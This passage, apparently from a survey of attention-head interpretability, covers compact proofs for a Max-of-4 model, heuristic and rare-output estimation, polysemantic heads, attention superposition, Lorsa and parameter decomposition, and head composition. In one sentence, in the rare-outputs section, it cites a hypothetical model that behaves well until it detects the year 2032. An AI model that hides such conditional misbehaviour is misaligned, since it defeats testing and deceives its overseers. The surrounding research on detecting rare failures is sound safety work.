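The main test case was the one-head model described earlier that outputs the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Its residual stream is 32 numbers wide, and it has no MLP, bias terms or layer normalisation. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random inputs, and their average accuracy was 0.9992.

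The head attends more to larger numbers. Each extra unit adds 1.236 to the score, which multiplies the weight by 3.44. The hardest inputs are therefore those where the other three numbers are all one below the maximum, which then gets 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or about 53% of the attention. If the others are two below, it gets 80%, and if they are four below, it gets 98%.

Attending fully to a number raises its logit above the others by 21.7 on average. If attending to either number in the input raises its logit above the other's by this much, 53% attention to the right answer gives it a lead of only (0.53 − 0.47) × 21.7, or about 1.5. Reducing the gap between the scores from 1.236 to 1.10 would produce a tie. Only 252 of the 16.8 million inputs are this extreme, but small errors in the scores matter whenever the largest numbers are close together.

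### Convexity and the number of cases

A useful bound on the head's output has to account for how the attention a token gets depends on its value. The output is a weighted average, which can't be worse than its worst member, so we could bound it by assuming that all the attention goes to the worst token. But then none goes to the maximum, and the proved accuracy is zero.

Gross and colleagues do this by comparing mixed inputs with purer ones. For a given wrong answer, a token's contribution is how much attending to it favours that answer over the right one. Suppose the maximum has an exponentiated score of 4 and a contribution of −10. Of two smaller numbers, x has an exponentiated score of 1 and a contribution of 12, and y has an exponentiated score of 2 and a contribution of 3.

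| Other two tokens | Wrong answer's lead |
|---|---|
| x and x | (−40 + 12 + 12) / 6 = −2.67 |
| x and y | (−40 + 12 + 6) / 7 = −3.14 |
| y and y | (−40 + 6 + 6) / 8 = −3.50 |

Gross and colleagues prove that the mixed input always falls between the two pure ones, so if the model is right on both pure inputs, it must also be right on the mixed one. They bound the small effects of position separately by assuming the least favourable order.

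It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the number at the query position (the last of the four), and one other number, which may occur more than once. That leaves about 179,000 cases. Suppose the maximum is 50, the last number is 20, and exactly one of the first three numbers is 50. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such inputs. If 45 of the 50 smaller numbers pass the check for the two remaining places, the model must be right on all 3 × 45² = 6,075 inputs that use only those 45 numbers there.

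The calculation also works out the query-key and value-output tables once and then looks up their entries. It takes about 2^25 operations instead of 2^47, roughly four million times fewer, and proves that the average accuracy is at least 0.953. The model's actual accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher because the model gets some inputs right that the calculation can't count. Some of these inputs contain a number that fails the check by itself but causes no error in combination with the others.

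The advantage grows with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2^148 operations, 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The shorter proof takes under two minutes and gives an average bound of 88.4%. Vocabulary size is a bigger obstacle. The number of cases grows with its cube, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. A vocabulary as large as GPT-2's would produce more than 10^14 cases.

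### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

A proof that takes less than cubic time cannot check the third number individually. It can avoid doing so because the head gives little weight to numbers well below the maximum. At full attention, a smaller number can typically favour some wrong answer by about 43 logits. If it is one below the maximum, its lower attention weight cuts this to about 13, and if it is four below, to 0.3. The proof can therefore treat all numbers below some cutoff as a group and assume the worst output that any of them could produce. It counts inputs with a number between the cutoff and the maximum as errors, which make up about 6.9% of inputs in the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely.

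This sub-cubic proof also handles several parts of the model separately, taking the worst case of each, and these worst cases may contradict one another. Suppose one part contributes k and another −k, where k depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always zero, but the two separate minimums add up to −10. Gross and colleagues reduce the problem by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums. Without this trick, the bound is only half as high:

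| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 0.349 |
| Low-rank QK | 2^22 | 0.675 |
| Low-rank QK, error bounded by singular values only | 2^22 | 0.284 |

The low-rank QK proof relies on one component explaining nearly all of the query-key table. With a vocabulary of v tokens and a residual stream of width d, multiplying out the full table takes on the order of v²d operations. Finding its main components from the smaller matrices that make it up takes on the order of vd², which is fewer by a factor of v/d. That factor is only 2 here, and the proof's extra steps add more operations than this saves, so the table shows no saving. For a model with GPT-2's vocabulary and width, the factor would be about 65. However, Gross and colleagues found no similar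 shortcut for the OV table, so the total number of operations in the proof would still grow with v²d.

The low-rank proof loses accuracy because it replaces the rest of the table with a single limit on how far the rest could shift one score relative to another. The proof then has to allow for a shift of that size, in the most harmful direction, on every input. The size of the loss depends on how the limit is calculated. Adding up how much each row of a matrix varies gives a bound of 0.675, while using only the largest singular value gives 0.284. A similar simplification of the direct path, by which the last number's embedding affects the logits without passing through the head, gives 0.633 with the better limit and about 0.000003 with singular values alone.

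Some evidence suggests that these bounds measure the quality of an explanation. When Gross and colleagues applied the same kind of proof to all 151 models, the bound tended to be higher for models whose query-key table was closer to rank one, where the explanation leaves less out. But across different kinds of proof, the bound is lower for proofs that rely on more understanding, because they also compress the model more. Comparing two explanations by their bounds is therefore fair only if the proofs are about equally long.

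### How small errors compound

The part of the query-key table that the main components leave out is a product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, W_Q, W_K and the key-side embeddings, each without its strongest directions. The entries of all four look like random noise. What matters is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the product, since only differences between scores affect attention. Neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 in the full table (before the division by √d), so one can express each limit in steps of 7. These are the results for one model:

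| How one gets the largest difference | Result | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the product and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Add up the variation within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 |

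The actual error is less than a third of a step. The last limit is large enough to allow the head to prefer 0 to 63. Each limit is valid, but multiplying limits for separate matrices assumes that the directions one matrix amplifies most are also the ones the next matrix amplifies most. This hardly ever happens in noise, but ruling it out requires multiplying the matrices, which the shorter proof was meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues used the one-matrix-at-a-time method for the QK step, the average bound on accuracy fell to 0.316.

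This model had a single attention layer. In a deeper network, the errors from each layer would pass through all the later ones, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors don't build up. If so, even a nearly complete account of every head in a language model might not lead to a useful bound. They suggest considering a typical case instead of the worst case.

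### Typical-case estimates

Suppose 100 errors of size 0.1 add up, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. In the worst case the total is 10. If the errors are independent, its typical size is 0.1 × √100 = 1. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose estimating in the second way, by assuming independence, as a general alternative to proof. Their principle is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y when nothing is known about how X and Y are related. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit that also funded the work on compact proofs.

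Mathematicians use this principle informally. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime should be about 1/(ln N)². Known relations between the two events, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd when x is odd, raise the estimate by about 30%. But the same reasoning fails for x and x + 1, because one of them is always even. Any such estimate is therefore provisional, since taking another relation into account could change it.

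Christiano and colleagues want a program called a heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. The estimator would always return a number, whereas a proof checker returns no verdict until it receives a valid proof. Further arguments could change the estimate, sometimes making it less accurate. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have, and knew of no estimator that had all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

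Gross and colleagues' leftover matrices show what one gains and what one gives up. When they filled the four matrices with random numbers of the same typical size, the largest difference within a row was about 1.31 on average. That is much closer to the true 1.85 than 97 is, but it is too low, by about four standard deviations. The leftovers evidently contain some structure after all, and a safety guarantee based on the random estimate would have been slightly too optimistic. (Gibson's constant for the softmax sum relies on the same presumption, because it treats the earlier tokens in a text as independent.)

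### Rare outputs

Typical-case estimates are most attractive for events too rare to find by testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure might never appear in a random sample but become common once the inputs change.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares ways to estimate how often a language model with one to four layers will output a particular unlikely token. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects the estimate for that selection. Quadratic logit decomposition works with the activations just before the unembedding. It splits each activation into a part along a direction that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. So a thousand runs of the model yield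 a million artificial activations, some of which may produce the rare token even if none of the real ones did.

Combining the parts freely is valid only if they are independent. The method first rescales the activations to make the two parts uncorrelated, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is a weaker condition than independence and can leave the estimate biased. For example, a number drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square, even though the number completely determines the square. Importance sampling was more accurate in the 2024 tests. Both approaches require many forward passes, so neither predicts the model's behaviour from the weights alone.

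### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted the more definite goal of deriving estimates from a network's structure that are at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. *competing with sampling* (2025) explains why structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10^−18, so seeing it once would take about 10^18 random samples. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million samples in total.

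The explanation that supplies such facts doesn't have to be readable. It can be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it. Query-key analysis, by contrast, looks for matches a person can name, and compact proofs favor short explanations. The goal is also partly vague, because the center has no formal definition of an estimate that comes from structure. A rough test is that the algorithm uses no random samples.

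Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reached the goal for MLPs with random weights. They estimate such a network's average output over random inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They track the cumulants of the activations from layer to layer, rather than individual inputs. Cumulants summarize a distribution by its means, its covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far it is from normal. They calculate exactly how a weight matrix changes the cumulants. For the nonlinear function after it, they use a series approximation and drop the small terms.

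For a network of width n, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε² if the depth is fixed, the nonlinear functions are polynomials and ε is small enough. They also tested it on networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and the more usual ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Over a wide range of operation counts, it was more accurate than sampling with the same number of operations, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many to reach the same accuracy. It often took longer to run, because they had not optimised the code for the hardware.

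The advantage is greater for rare events. Sampling with N inputs gives almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%, using about as many operations as sampling.

Greater depth makes the problem harder. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant in the summary. At a width of 256, going from 4 layers to 32 would then raise this limit 64-fold for K = 2 and 512-fold for K = 3. The center has since run a public competition, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, on estimating the average activation of each neuron. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper,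 2026) describes an entry that passes means, second moments and some third-order cumulants through 32 layers without sampling. The entry relies partly on a trained component, so it is not purely reasoning from the weights.

### Trained networks and attention

These methods depend on the weights being random. In a wide random network, activations stay close to a normal distribution, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can make some higher-order terms much more important, and an algorithm that drops them would miss what the network has learned. The Alignment Research Center hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which terms to keep, and to update that advice at each step of training. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second set of weights.

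None of these MLPs contains an attention head. A head would add at least two complications, since its scores multiply activations from two positions and its softmax divides by a sum over all positions. *competing with sampling* lists even random transformers as an open question.

Compact proofs cover trained attention, but only in one-layer models without MLPs or layer normalisation, on a task where a single rule explains almost everything. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach can reach larger models, and argue that this depends largely on whether researchers can find faithful explanations of those models. The explanations of language model heads in earlier sections are far from that standard. Even in the Max-of-4 model, where the largest singular value of the query-key table is about 600 times the next, the best low-rank proof accounts for only about two thirds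 of the inputs.

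## When a single head is the wrong unit to explain

The head in the Max-of-4 model does one job and does it alone, which is part of the reason a proof about it is possible. In a language model, engineers choose the number of heads before training, and nothing forces training to give each head exactly one behaviour. Explaining heads one at a time can then fail in three ways:

- **Polysemantic heads.** One head carries out several unrelated behaviours, so no single description fits it, although a separate description of each behaviour might.
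- **Attention superposition.** Several heads share one behaviour, and none of them shows it clearly by itself.
- **High-rank behaviours.** The behaviour is a single one, but it matches or copies information along many independent directions. Regrouping the heads doesn't help, because the behaviour itself is complicated.

These can also occur together. A head might have three behaviours and share each of them with other heads.

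### Polysemantic heads and polysemantic neurons

The first two terms come from research on MLP neurons. A neuron's output is one number multiplied by a fixed vector, so it always writes in the same direction. If a neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text, its output alone doesn't show which of them occurred. Later layers have to combine it with the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two, which in the case of neurons amounts to superposition.

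Luger and colleagues point out that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. Its OV matrix can use as many independent directions as the head dimension, often 64 or 128. The head can therefore write information about years in one direction and information about line breaks in another, and later layers can read either one from this head alone.

The behaviours still share a softmax. Suppose a query can attend to 22 tokens, and matching tokens score 4 while the others score 0. A single match gets 72% of the attention. If two behaviours each match a different token from the same query position, each match gets only 42%. A head can avoid this interference if its behaviours start from different kinds of query token.

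Like heads, some neurons are hard to explain on their own. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded mainly to "it's", "and/" and phrases such as "many of". No other neuron distinguished the three, but the model still made sensible predictions after each by using the rest of the residual stream. In another model, the MLP's output replaced the residual stream instead of being added to it. One neuron there responded weakly to personal pronouns and strongly to the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model used the strength of the response to tell them apart.

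### Four heads on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis because heads often behave differently on ordinary text than on the task where researchers first noticed them. They used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The easiest example to understand is an induction head that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. QK attributions show a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line pairing with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head differs from literal induction only in its looser matching. On the output side, it still reads a line break and promotes another one. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. The standard induction score counts only attention after exact repeats, so it underrates all these heads and led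 to a description of induction heads that was right in kind but too limited.

The line-width head from the earlier study of line breaking is polysemantic. In that study, it attends from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second token of a year to the first, and from a later piece of a long word to an earlier piece, such as from "ability" to "interpret". Luger and colleagues took the token pairs that produced the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and few examples fell outside the three.

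PCA can mislead, because the directions that vary most need not affect the attention score. A better test would be to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check that together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues have not done this but would like to see it. Still, the line-breaking study had found only one of this head's three behaviours. Even after Luger and colleagues identified the year behaviour, they could not have predicted from the attributions for 1776 that the matching stops at 1986.

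### One behaviour or many?

The third head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activate it most is a multiple-choice question, and PCA shows one continuous cloud instead of clusters. Luger and colleagues therefore computed attributions on other texts, including a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, query features indicating that the model was about to produce a certain kind of content matched key features that marked such content as relevant, and the head then copied that content.

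The features were different each time. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. This could be one general behaviour or many specific ones with the same form. The researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that pointed in a similar direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones also marked relevant content of some kind, although they were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The result was the same on the query side. When the researchers did this for a year feature in the line-width head, all the closest features were about years.

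Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single behaviour, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on new text. (The cosines are also weaker evidence than they look, because similarity between keys depends partly on the arbitrary choice of coordinates described earlier.)

A penalty that Jermyn and colleagues designed for an earlier project gives one way to draw the line. They trained a layer with many heads to imitate an attention layer, and penalised each head by

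(sum of singular values of W_QK × sum of singular values of W_OV)^β

with β between ½ and 1. Suppose every singular value is 1, β is 0.75, and there are four possible matches and four possible outputs:

| Behaviour | Penalty for one head | Penalty for separate rank-one heads |
|---|---|---|
| Each match has its own output | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 4 heads × 1 = 4 |
| Any match can go with any output | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 16 heads × 1 = 16 |

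The penalty therefore favours splitting unrelated skip-trigrams into separate heads while keeping an induction head whole. By this standard, the answer-selection head would probably count as one unit, since it copies whatever content the match leads to. The project produced some interpretable heads, but the results were messy. Jermyn and colleagues suspect they had not found a good way to train the layer.

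Even if the answer-selection head has one behaviour, that behaviour may need many dimensions, and Luger and colleagues think it may be impossible to reduce it to a few. Researchers have interpreted features with two to six dimensions, as in the study of line breaking, but have little experience with features that approach the full head dimension. On the output side, Jermyn and colleagues had expected to find many behaviours that move one direction of information and a few, such as copying, that move a great deal. Instead, they found a continuous range from small to large, with no natural sizes.

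### A rule that fits the test sentences

The fourth head mostly attends between places, people and teams. In one text it attends from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In a test sentence it attends from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played there. These examples led to the 185 test sentences described earlier, on which the head showed a 98% preference for the foreign city. Luger and colleagues call this behaviour same-set suppression.

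They also found the rule in the head's queries and keys. They computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query and the average key to remove what all countries or all cities share. A country's query then had an average cosine of −0.47 with its own cities' keys and +0.01 with other cities' keys. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a cosine of +0.17, so the query and key weights reverse the sign of the relationship.

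Ordinary text fits this rule much less well. Some of the head's strongest examples are not about places at all, and others contain only places from the same region. In one text, the head gives 87% of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest term in the score pairs an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature at "a". The text is about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. (This is a case of composition.)

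Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to 0.08, and using "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, cut it to 0.10. Luger and colleagues then tried 51 other African countries and found a median of 0.27. So the rule explains why Zambia gets little attention, but not why Ivory Coast gets three times as much as a typical foreign country. The result for the 185 sentences alone also gives no reason to expect attention to "a", which is not a place.

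The 98% figure shows that the mechanism exists and works reliably in sentences of that form, but not how much of the head's behaviour it covers. None of these four heads has a figure comparable to the 76.9% for GPT-2's copy-suppression head.

### Do heads share behaviours?

Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, but in May 2026 they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear in a few heads together. The heads that jointly predict line breaks don't qualify, because each makes sense by itself.

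Superposition appears in a toy model from 2024. Anthropic generated random attention patterns and OV weights for five imaginary heads, then trained a smaller model to reproduce their combined effect with only two heads. The two heads represented all five in a regular geometric arrangement, though usually only when the OV weights were sparse. The model received the five attention patterns and only had to learn how to add them together, whereas a real head would have to produce the combined pattern from its queries and keys, through a softmax. The experiment suggests that heads could share outputs in this way, but it does not test whether a QK matrix could learn the required attention patterns.

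In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence" of attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They used multi-token transcoders, which describe an attention layer as a large set of features, each able to use a mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the description usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

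This evidence is an average over many features and doesn't identify any particular shared behaviour, so it is compatible with the lack of a confirmed example. It may also have a less interesting explanation. If two heads do the same thing, a feature that can use both will reproduce the layer better, even though each head can be understood on its own.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* gives one case of such duplication. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of simpler heads, together called Lorsa. In Pythia-160M, about half of the simpler heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. One simpler head, which performs induction for the word "you", came almost equally from two heads in the same layer. But both of those are themselves induction heads, so this is not the kind of example Luger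 and colleagues want.

The best later candidate comes from Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small language model's weights, published a day after HeadVis. In the second layer, which has six heads, they subtracted the contribution of the almost always active pair described earlier. Attention to recent tokens then disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong. One of those heads is a recognisable previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The others mix this behaviour with different ones, so it would be harder to notice there.

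The pair for punctuation and line breaks also works in nearly all six heads, but at different ranges. One head attends to boundaries many tokens back, and another only to very recent ones. These results show that one query-key match can operate in many heads at once. They only partly meet Luger and colleagues' standard, since some of the heads show the behaviour clearly on their own, and the model has only 67 million parameters.

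The heads may share the previous-token behaviour because each can carry only part of the information. A head in this model can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues compared what the heads read and found little more overlap than expected by chance, and in some cases less. They consider this weak evidence that the heads collect different information from the same recent tokens.

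### Units to replace heads

If heads are the wrong units, researchers need others. Four methods offer candidates, but they account for the attention pattern in different ways:

| Method | Unit | Source of the attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention outputs | A direction in the layer's output | The model's own patterns, left unexplained |
| Multi-token transcoder | A feature that moves from one position to another | A fixed mixture of the model's own patterns |
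| Lorsa | A simple head that writes in one direction | New queries and keys, which groups of heads share |
| Parameter decomposition | A rank-one piece of a weight matrix | The model's own query and key weights, split into pairs |

An SAE trained on the output of a whole attention layer can separate the behaviours of a polysemantic head if the head writes them in different directions. It can also combine a behaviour shared by several heads into one feature. Its features are often interpretable, but they describe what attention moved to the query position. Jermyn and colleagues found them moderately useful for tracing a model's computation but no help in explaining why the model attended where it did.

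A multi-token transcoder gives a more complete account of the movement. It detects a feature at the key position, moves it using a fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns, and writes a direction at the query position. If the mixture is 0.6 of one head and 0.4 of another, and the two heads give a token weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the feature arrives from that token with 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% of its strength. The mixture can include negative amounts. Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and one attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. The patterns still come from the original model, so the transcoder shows which heads moved the information but not why they attended there.

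### Learning new queries and keys

Lorsa is more ambitious because its heads compute their own attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* trains about 6,000 Lorsa heads to replace the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M, with 64 active at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, it trains about 32,000 per layer to replace 32 heads. Each Lorsa head reads one direction at the key position and writes one direction at the query position.

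Some of the replacements respond to very specific inputs. When Llama computes 36 + 62, three of them respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three others identify 62 in a similar way. In an automated test of how well a language model could explain the units from examples, Lorsa scored better than SAEs in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with 15 ties.

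Lorsa's query-key side is less simple because it keeps the original heads' full 64 or 128 dimensions, since smaller query-key spaces hurt performance. To limit the number of weights, each group of 64 or 128 replacement heads shares one set of query and key weights. Heads in a group therefore have the same attention pattern, even if their functions are unrelated. That pattern is no easier to explain than an ordinary head's.

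A Lorsa head's attention pattern may also be one the original model never had, because Lorsa is trained to reproduce the layer's output, not its attention. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the output unexplained when it learned new query and key weights, and 12.4% when the original weights were held fixed. The learned weights must therefore differ from the model's own in a way that helps Lorsa imitate the layer's output, but this makes Lorsa a less direct explanation of where the layer attends.

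Luger and colleagues also object that each unit in the first three methods writes in only one direction, so a behaviour such as induction, which can copy almost anything, breaks up into many units. Lorsa has separate induction heads for surnames, abbreviations, the fragment "ve" and Italian text, among others. Luger and colleagues suggest trying these methods on a few early heads that researchers already understand. They expect a successful method to find three units in the line-width head and one high-rank unit in the answer-selection head.

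Researchers have nevertheless started using Lorsa to trace computations through whole models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa with a similar replacement for the MLPs.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids the problem of an unfaithful imitation by staying with the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix and write it as a sum of rank-one pieces. They do the same for the keys. Each query piece reads one direction r from the residual stream and writes a vector u_h into the query space of each head h. Each key piece likewise reads a direction s and writes v_h. The pair's contribution to the score in head h is then, up to the usual scaling and leaving rotary encodings aside,

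(r · x_q) (s · x_k) (u_h · v_h)

The first two factors are the same in every head, so the pair detects the same match in each one. Only the last factor, which sets how strongly the match affects attention, varies between heads. One pair can therefore describe a behaviour that many heads share. A polysemantic head gets contributions from several pairs.

Each piece covers all the heads by design, so some weight in every head is only weak evidence of a shared behaviour. The removal experiments are much better evidence. The method can also find mostly local behaviours. For example, the pair that links forms of "to be" with "it" has its main effect in one head and a smaller effect in a second.

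The method has a strict condition that the model's output must stay the same when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed. Suppose two pieces contribute 5 and −5 to a score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues use this condition to prevent the method from creating a separate piece for every kind of text. When they allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, while competing methods kept splitting their features further. About 10,000 pieces were in use across the whole model, and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

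The condition also reveals explanations that are too simple. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six pieces raises this to 0.895, so those six could seem to be a complete explanation. But when an optimiser switches the other pieces on and off to lower the probability as much as it can, the probability falls below 0.0005. A search that takes this test into account keeps 150 pieces, and even then the probability can fall to 0.443.

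In this example, "lost" attends to "princess" as part of a general tendency to attend to the previous token, through query and key pieces that are active on almost every token. The value and output pieces carry the information that the noun is female. An analyst who looked only for a query-key match between "lost" and "princess" would miss that information.

High-rank behaviours are another problem for the method, besides the small size of the model and the damage that harmful combinations can still do. Each piece has rank one, so the method splits a behaviour with ten dimensions into many pieces, which someone then has to regroup. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces that tend to be needed at the same token. But in an induction head, the query pieces act at one token and the key pieces at another, so this procedure may never group the two halves of the match together.

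## From one head's attention to the behaviour of the network

A head's attention depends on two residual stream vectors, and other parts of the model have written most of what those vectors contain. An explanation of a single head, or of a rank-one piece of its weights, takes these vectors as given. The induction head is a good example of how much this can leave out.

### Two heads that work as one

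Induction requires two heads in different layers. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and writes the previous token's identity into the current position. The residual stream at "Sally" then also contains the information that the previous token was "Aunt". When the second "Aunt" is the query, the later head matches it with this information, attends to "Sally" and copies the name.

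In a two-layer model without MLPs, one can write this out exactly, leaving aside position vectors and normalisation. If the earlier head puts all its attention on the previous token, the residual stream at key position k is e_k + W_OV^early e_(k−1), where e is a token's embedding. The later head's query-key product is then

e_q^T W_QK^late e_k + e_q^T W_QK^late W_OV^early e_(k−1)

The first term is an entry in the later head's own token table. The second contains the composed matrix W_QK^late W_OV^early, which compares the query token with the token before the key. Multiplying this matrix by the embeddings on both sides gives a second token table. In an induction head, the large entries of this table lie on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same.

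The text "Aunt Sally met Uncle Bob. Aunt" has seven tokens, counting the full stop. If the first term is zero for every pair and the second adds 5 when the two tokens match, "Sally" scores 5 and the other six tokens score 0, so "Sally" gets 96% of the attention. If the two names swap places, "Bob" gets 96%. The later head's own table contains only zeros in both cases, so someone who read only that table would conclude that the head has no preferences.

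The composed table comes from the weights alone, but the second term also depends on the earlier head's attention pattern. If that head put only 60% of its attention on the previous token and the rest had no effect, the matching term would shrink to 3 and "Sally" would get 77%. A previous-token head attends mainly by position, so one can assume its pattern without running the model. If the earlier head's pattern depends on the text, one has to compute it first.

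A later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways:

| Type of composition | Later head reads the earlier output in its | Composed matrix | Effect on the later head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Keys | W_QK^late W_OV^early | Changes where it attends |
| Query | Queries | (W_OV^early)^T W_QK^late | Changes where it attends |
| Value | Values | W_OV^late W_OV^early | Changes what it moves |

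With value composition, two heads act like a single head. For example, two previous-token heads in a row move information forward by two tokens. Heads linked by query or key composition can't be combined this way, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

Researchers analysed a small two-layer model of this kind and found strong key composition between one first-layer head and several induction heads, but no significant query or value composition. The induction heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where learned associations between words could not have helped. This supports the idea that the heads match identical tokens.

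The same expansion becomes unmanageable in larger models. With 12 heads per layer and no MLPs, the residual stream after one layer is a sum of 13 parts, one from the embedding and one from each head. A score in the second layer therefore has 13 × 13 = 169 terms, and one in the third layer has 28,561. Real models also have MLPs between the attention layers. An MLP's output is not a sum of separate effects of its inputs, so the exact expansion stops at the first MLP.

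### Communication channels between heads

A composition score uses the weights to estimate how strongly two heads are connected. It is the overall size (Frobenius norm) of the composed matrix, divided by the sizes of the two matrices that make it up. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried this score on GPT-2 small with the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which uses the sentences about Mary and John from earlier sections. Researchers already knew which heads were involved in this task. "Inhibition" heads make a later "name mover" head attend less to the repeated name, so that it copies the other one. But pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

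The score became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues split each head's matrix into its 64 singular components. One component of the inhibition head L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average component for its connection to the name mover L9H9. Deleting the strongest component of one inhibition head generally weakened inhibition by 7–14%. They called these components communication channels of one or two dimensions, and used them to trace most of the known IOI circuit without running the model.

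They found channels for query and value composition but not for key composition, the type that induction heads rely on. They also started from heads whose roles were already known. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* adds that the singular directions a head uses vary with the input, so a fixed score between two heads can't show which channel matters for a given text.

### Tracing the causes of attention with ACC++

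*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces the channels separately for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, improves on an earlier method, attention-causal communication (ACC). ACC++ starts from a head that attends strongly to one token and finds which earlier parts of the model caused that attention.

ACC++ takes the token's embedding and the output of each earlier head and MLP at the query position, and splits each of them along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix. Each pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 118 components before it and 64 directions, which makes about 7,500 candidates. The key side has the same number, and removing a key-side candidate means removing it at every key position, because the attention weights depend on all the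 keys.

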